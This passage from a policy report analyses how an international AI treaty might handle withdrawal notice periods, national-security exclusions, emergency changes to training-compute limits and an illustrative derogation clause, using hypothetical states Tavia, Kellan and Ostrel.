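A long notice period is dangerous when the threat comes from a state that never signed the treaty. Suppose Tavia and Kellan have paused their AI development under a treaty, and Ostrel, which has not signed, starts building a data centre on 1 January. Tavia discovers the project and gives notice of withdrawal on 1 March, and the data centre opens on 1 May.

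With four months' notice, Tavia is free on 1 July, two months after Ostrel began its research. With 12 months' notice, it must wait until the following March, which gives Ostrel a ten-month head start. If the pause was a year old when the data centre opened and Ostrel resembled Gan's follower, Ostrel would overtake Tavia in less than nine months, while Tavia was still keeping its promise to Kellan.

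The same 12 months would protect Kellan if Tavia were exaggerating the danger. Tavia might have idle data centres and a finished plan for a new system, and need only an excuse to start building. Four months would give Kellan little time to investigate, let alone gather allies and press Tavia to stay.

MIRI and Finke choose different periods partly because they make different assumptions about Ostrel. Under the MIRI draft, members can sabotage or bomb Ostrel's data centre, so Tavia does not have to leave the treaty to protect itself. Finke assumes that members may be unable to predict or prevent an outsider's growth, so it lets them leave quickly. MIRI's twelve-month notice period is reasonable only if members could stop Ostrel, which would be very hard if it had nuclear weapons or a powerful ally.

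Drafters who were unsure how much notice to require could write two periods into the treaty. A state would normally have to wait 12 months, but only four if inspectors confirmed that an outsider had the chips for a forbidden training run and was building a data centre for it. The CFE Treaty similarly gave states a separate right to leave over certain arms build-ups. Tavia could not invent a threat to use the shorter period, because inspectors could look for the data centre, and a large one is hard to hide. The rule would fail if Ostrel found a way to train its system in many small, scattered buildings.

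Even four months could become too long as the pause went on. A rival six months behind the leader but with equal computing power would catch up in 1.22 months if it began two years into Gan's pause. The MIRI draft lets the treaty's technical body revise the limits on training as AI changes, but it fixes the notice period in the main text, where only the Council can change it, by consensus. The time a state needs to get ahead also depends on how AI changes, so members would have to review the notice period at least as often as the training limits.

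## Which duties could an AI treaty suspend in a crisis, and which should it protect?

A member of an AI treaty that discovers an outside rival building a forbidden data centre may want to train one stronger system quickly and then return to the limit, without leaving the treaty. Neither the MIRI draft nor Finke's design lets a member do this on its own. Existing AI law offers little guidance because it mostly excludes security instead of regulating what governments may do in an emergency.

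### Security exclusions in existing AI law

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy opened for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3 (Council of Europe, 2024), a state need not apply the convention to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", but those activities must still comply with international law and respect the state's democratic institutions. The convention excludes national defence completely. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights or democracy.

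The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence has 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan but not China, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Only the European Union has ratified it, in May 2026, and the database shows no date of entry into force.

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 has a similar exclusion for AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. "Exclusively" makes this narrower than the convention's "related to", since a system that an army shares with the ordinary police falls under the Act. The Act also has a small emergency clause, Article 46, which lets a national authority permit a high-risk system before its assessment is complete, but only for exceptional reasons, such as public security, and for a limited period.

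An exclusion constrains a government less than a derogation does. Suppose Tavia's security service wants an AI system that picks out possible saboteurs at train stations. If the treaty excludes national security, the government can decide that the system is a security matter, and the treaty never applies to it. The government can then use the system without an emergency, without telling anyone and with no end date. Under a derogation clause like Article 4 of the ICCPR, it would have to declare an emergency, name the duty it was setting aside, justify the system and stop using it when the danger had passed.

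Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the convention's Article 3 a blanket exemption. It notes that, according to the convention's official commentary, the exemption applies whatever type of organisation carries out the activity, so it can cover a private contractor as well as an army. SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, as saying that the convention's principles and obligations were so "fraught with caveats" that they raised serious questions about effective enforcement. Before governments settled the text, CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023), a position paper by non-governmental organisations, argued that security restrictions must be lawful, necessary and proportionate.

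Some governments might not have signed without the national security exclusion, and their armies remain bound by other human rights treaties. A treaty that limited AI for the sake of security could not make the same exception, because it would exempt the military projects that other members would fear most.

### Changing the limits for everyone

The published drafts include ways to adjust without any country withdrawing. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets limits on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. Anyone may use up to 10²² operations without approval. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and training above that is banned. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese system that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

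The head of the treaty's technical body may change these levels immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and the United States or China can veto it. This power seems intended for tightening the rules, for instance if a new method made small training runs dangerous, but the wording would also let the head raise a limit.

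Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips would need two years to reach the banned level of training. At the same efficiency, 100,000 such chips would reach it in less than three hours, and in 30 days they could carry out about 250 times the permitted amount. Raising the limits for even 30 days could therefore have permanent results, so drafters should probably let the head of the technical body lower the limits in an emergency but not raise them.

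The draft's rule on moving chips is a better model. Normally a member must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before moving chips. In an emergency it may move them first, then report as soon as practicable and let inspectors confirm that the transfer happened as reported. The technical body can also approve larger training runs for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

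Larger changes take longer. The Executive Council can amend the text by consensus, and all members meet every three years to review it. Scher and colleagues think even three years may be too long. Such reviews can also end without an agreed document, as the last three of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's five-yearly conferences did.

Finke focuses on how the limits should eventually end, and compares conditions for raising them. The table gives some of the ratings. "Accuracy" means how well a condition tracks the real danger, and "sovereignty" means how much freedom it leaves each state.

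| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| One state's withdrawal over extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| A period without AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| Creation of a joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |

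Finke gives accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty, which favours preparedness. But a good test of preparedness is hard to write. Finke describes one in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Treaty members who had relied on the first result would have relaxed their limits too early.

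A period without incidents is easier to confirm, but a government that wanted to keep the limits could stage an incident. An absence of incidents under the limits is also weak evidence of what would happen without them. Scher and colleagues would wait until several conditions were met together, including years of success in safety research and strong controls on misuse.

All these methods except withdrawal change the rules for every member, and most need the consent of the leading powers. They suit a danger that everyone recognises, but a state facing its own emergency would have to persuade its main rival to agree to a change that makes that state stronger.

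### An illustrative derogation clause

A derogation clause could give states an option between joint adjustment and exit. The example below was written for this report and is not taken from any treaty or published draft. It uses the MIRI draft's training limit of 10²⁴ operations.

| Term | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Inspectors confirm that another member has broken the limit, or that an outside state has the chips and a nearly finished data centre for a forbidden run. An armed attack, or a cyberattack that disables essential services, also qualifies. The state must explain why permitted AI systems are not enough. | Other members can check whether these events have happened. |
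| Notice | 72 hours before training starts, naming the place, the purpose and the amount of computing. | A large data centre can pass the limit in hours, so a notice sent afterwards would be too late. |
| Ceiling | One training run of up to 10²⁵ operations. | A time limit alone does not restrict how powerful a system the state can train. |
| Expiry | 30 days, with one renewal if the other Council members agree. | The state cannot keep extending its own emergency. |
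| Review | Independent experts report within seven days. If they find no qualifying event, training stops within 24 hours. | An invented emergency ends quickly. |
| Access | Other members' inspectors stay at the site throughout, and the finished system remains there under their supervision. | The others can see that the state is keeping to the ceiling. |
| Price | The state keeps a quarter of its large chip clusters switched off for the next six months. It pays nothing if another member's violation was the trigger. | The state has a reason not to use the clause lightly, and its rivals get some compensation. |

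With 20,000 H100 chips, a state would take about six days to reach the ceiling. According to MIRI's *Summary*, developers had trained about 30 models above that level by 2025, beginning with GPT-4. A new system of the same size would be much more capable because training methods have improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, two years of progress is worth about as much as a tenfold increase in computing, so members would have to lower the ceiling if methods kept improving.

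In the inland-sea treaty, Tavia's neighbours could accept its extra frigate more easily if they were allowed to build one too. Letting states match each other works less well as compensation for AI, because it would produce a second system that might be dangerous. Switching off some of Tavia's chips would reduce its advantage without anyone training another system, and the MIRI draft already provides for inspectors to confirm that chips are off. Because the amount switched off is a share of what a state owns, even a rich state could not treat the loss as trivial.

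The figure of a quarter for six months is a guess. As the fee example showed, a lasting gain narrows the range of fees that work, and nobody yet knows what a temporary lead in AI is worth. If a state values that lead more than membership of the treaty, no fee will stop it from misusing the clause.

### Which duties belong in the core?

The clause suspends only the training limit, but a government in a crisis might also want relief from an AI treaty's other duties.

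| Duty | May a state suspend it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on large training runs | Yes, up to the ceiling | This is the relief a threatened state is most likely to need, and inspectors can measure how much it takes. |
| Waiting for inspectors to approve medium-sized runs | Yes, if it gives notice instead | A rival could withhold approval during the crisis, and these runs are below the banned level. |
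| Declaring chips | Only the deadline | Once chips have left the register, other members may never be sure of finding them all. |
| Admitting inspectors | No, though access may take another form at secret sites | Without inspectors, a limited suspension looks the same as a breakout. |
| Bans on dangerous research | No | Nobody can take back a discovery, and it may reduce the computing needed to build a dangerous system. |
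| Reporting dangerous AI incidents | No, though a state may hold back secret details for a time | Others may face the same danger within hours, and reporting costs little. |

The argument for allowing states to suspend the training limit, the treaty's main promise, is that it has a safety margin. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expect AI systems to become dangerous, partly to allow for better methods. But nobody knows where the danger begins, so the margin may not exist, and a tenfold increase in the limit might allow dangerous systems to be trained. No emergency could justify suspending Article I of their draft, which bans superintelligence itself.

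The research ban has no similar margin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for training by a factor of about seven. A small team could make the next such discovery on ordinary equipment, and inspectors might not notice. Tavia can still do defensive research during a crisis, because the draft permits work on specific applications that does not make AI more capable in general.

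Two less obvious duties in the MIRI draft should stay in force along with inspections. Members would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other monitoring, a promise copied from the ABM Treaty. They would also promise to protect whistleblowers, who may be the only source of information about a secret military project. A government with nothing to hide could keep both promises in wartime without weakening its defence much.

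### The clause in four crises

**A member cheats.** Inspectors find that Kellan has trained a system with five times the permitted computing. Tavia could already suspend the treaty under the Vienna Convention's rule on material breach, but the clause gives it a milder option. Tavia announces a training run of the same size, starts it three days later and lets Kellan's inspectors watch, so Kellan can see that Tavia is only catching up. Tavia pays nothing because Kellan caused the crisis.

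The clause is of little use if Kellan's system is far above the ceiling, since Tavia could not lawfully catch up. It might also weaken deterrence, because a government may be more willing to cheat if it expects a measured reply than if it expects the whole treaty to collapse. Drafters should therefore state that the clause does not affect the right to suspend the treaty for breach.

**An outside state nears the limit.** Ostrel, which never signed, has enough chips for a forbidden training run and a data centre that will open in a month. Under Finke's design, Tavia would have to give four months' notice and leave the treaty before starting its own run, whereas the clause would let it start after three days and remain a member. Kellan's inspectors would stay in Tavia, so Kellan would have less reason to restart its own programme.

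But Ostrel's data centre will still be there after 30 days. If Kellan keeps agreeing to new suspensions, the exception becomes the norm, as it did when Peru repeatedly declared 60-day emergencies. If Kellan refuses, Tavia will probably leave. If the threat lasts, the members need to decide together to raise the limit or put pressure on Ostrel, and the clause can only give them a few weeks to do so. The clause also addresses only the danger of falling behind. If people might lose control of Ostrel's system, a second powerful system in Tavia could make matters worse.

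**A war or cyberattack creates demand for better defences.** Hackers shut down Tavia's electricity grid, and its engineers want an AI system that can find and repair software flaws before the attackers use them. The treaty may already allow much of what they need. The MIRI draft lets members keep using existing systems, so Tavia could run them on more of its chips, and the technical body might approve a specialised system as a safe use. Under the clause, Tavia must consider these options first.

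If Tavia still has to train a new system, three days' notice is tolerable, because training will take longer than that. The greater difficulty is that a system able to find flaws in Tavia's software can also find them in Kellan's. Tavia could reassure Kellan by sharing the flaws it finds in widely used programs, which would make both countries safer.

Sharing makes no sense if Kellan launched the attack. In a war between the two, Tavia would be very unlikely to admit Kellan's inspectors to a data centre that supports its army. Tavia might accept inspectors from neutral countries, but Kellan might not trust them. The clause would then fail in the kind of emergency where governments would most want it. Dropping the inspectors in wartime would not solve the problem, because each side would assume that the other was training AI systems without any limit.

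**Inspectors might learn military secrets.** Kellan's inspectors ask to enter a data centre where Tavia's air force plans its operations. Tavia does not need to suspend inspections, because the inspectors can work differently. Scher and colleagues allow less physical access and more automated monitoring at sensitive sites. They cite the INF Treaty as a precedent. Under that treaty, inspectors could weigh and sometimes x-ray large vehicles leaving certain missile factories, but could not enter the factories. At a data centre, inspectors could similarly measure electricity use, heat and network traffic.

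If these measurements cannot show what the chips are doing, the draft requires Tavia to switch them off. This rule is reasonable in peacetime, because a government can choose between revealing what its chips are doing and switching them off. But during a war, Tavia could not switch off a data centre that ran its air defences. Scher and colleagues also recognise that other members may resent lighter rules for some sites.

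An enemy could use a register of data centres as a list of targets. Tavia might want to move its chips and keep the new location secret until the bombing stopped. The rule on emergency transfers would let it move them without prior approval, but not hide them for long. A longer delay in disclosing the location would protect the chips from missiles, but it would also give Tavia time to train a forbidden system. Perhaps the best available compromise is for Tavia to tell a neutral country where the chips are, though Kellan would have to trust that country with its security.

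### Where the comparison with human rights fails

Human rights duties are not reciprocal, so Tavia's ban on demonstrations takes nothing from people in Kellan. A limit on AI is reciprocal, so if Tavia suspends it, Kellan may be in danger even if Tavia's emergency is real and its notice is honest. Kellan will therefore judge the suspension mainly by its effect on Kellan's own security. That is why the illustrative clause has a ceiling and imposes a burden on the state that uses it, neither of which the ICCPR needs. One advantage of reciprocity is that Kellan has a strong motive to check how Tavia uses its emergency powers, whereas governments have much less at stake in each other's curfews.

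Time limits would also be less effective in an AI treaty than in a human rights treaty. When a derogation from the right to liberty ends, the government can release the people it detained, although it cannot give them back the lost months. But an AI system built while the training limit was suspended would still exist after the suspension ended. Tavia could delete the system in front of the inspectors, but they could not prove that nobody had copied it, and Tavia's researchers would remember what they had learned from building it. The rule that the system must stay at one supervised site reduces the risk of copying, as long as the site is secure against theft and the inspectors remain.

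Under human rights law, no emergency can excuse some of the worst irreversible acts, such as torture and arbitrary killing. By the same reasoning, the training limit should be non-derogable if exceeding it could lead to human extinction. This is reason enough for anyone who shares the fears behind the MIRI draft to reject the illustrative clause. The clause is easier to defend if the members mainly fear falling behind one another and have strong evidence that systems below the ceiling are safe.

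An AI treaty would also lack courts that could enforce it. After judges ruled against Britain's law on detaining foreign suspects, Parliament replaced it, but no court could make the United States or China stop training an AI system. The experts in the illustrative clause might find that Tavia had invented its emergency, but Tavia could ignore them, as the American government ignored the trade panels that ruled against its steel tariffs. The experts' finding would matter only if it led other members to act.

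### Would a treaty be better without the clause?

The case for protecting inspections above all else rests on this dependence on other members, who can respond to a suspension in proportion only if they know how large it is. Russia did the reverse with New START, promising to keep to the warhead limits while refusing inspections. If it had instead exceeded the limits but allowed inspections, the United States would at least have known by how much, and the two sides could have used shared figures to negotiate a return to the limits.

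However, inspectors cannot stop anything themselves, so they might only observe while the members race. Continued inspection is valuable mainly if the other members can respond and would rather restore the limit than abandon it.

One argument against any derogation clause is that governments would use it more readily than the right to withdraw. Leaving a treaty is conspicuous and has lasting consequences, whereas a 30-day suspension sounds modest. Once Tavia had used the clause, Kellan might claim an emergency too, and step by step the two could lawfully exceed a limit that neither would have openly abandoned. Members who agree that an emergency is real can raise the limit together, so a clause that lets one state act alone would matter most when the others were unconvinced. Those are also the cases in which it is most likely to start a race.

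The opposing argument is that a government in serious danger will act whatever the treaty allows. Finke expects much the same of a state with no lawful way to leave a treaty. Ukraine had no lawful relief from the landmine ban during the war, so it claimed a suspension on its own terms, with no expiry date agreed with others and no duty to report its actions. Without an emergency clause, an AI treaty might lead a much more powerful state to make a similar declaration.

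A state whose data centres are under attack has good reason to declare its chips late, and a state with military secrets has good reason to keep inspectors out of certain rooms. A treaty can allow both at fairly low risk as long as other members can still count the chips and see how the state is using them. Allowing a member to train a stronger AI system is much more dangerous. If drafters doubt that they can measure the system's dangers in advance, they would do better to let a member suspend only deadlines and forms of access on its own, and to require the other leading members' consent for any increase in training. A state that could not get their consent could still withdraw, after a notice period that gave the others time to prepare.
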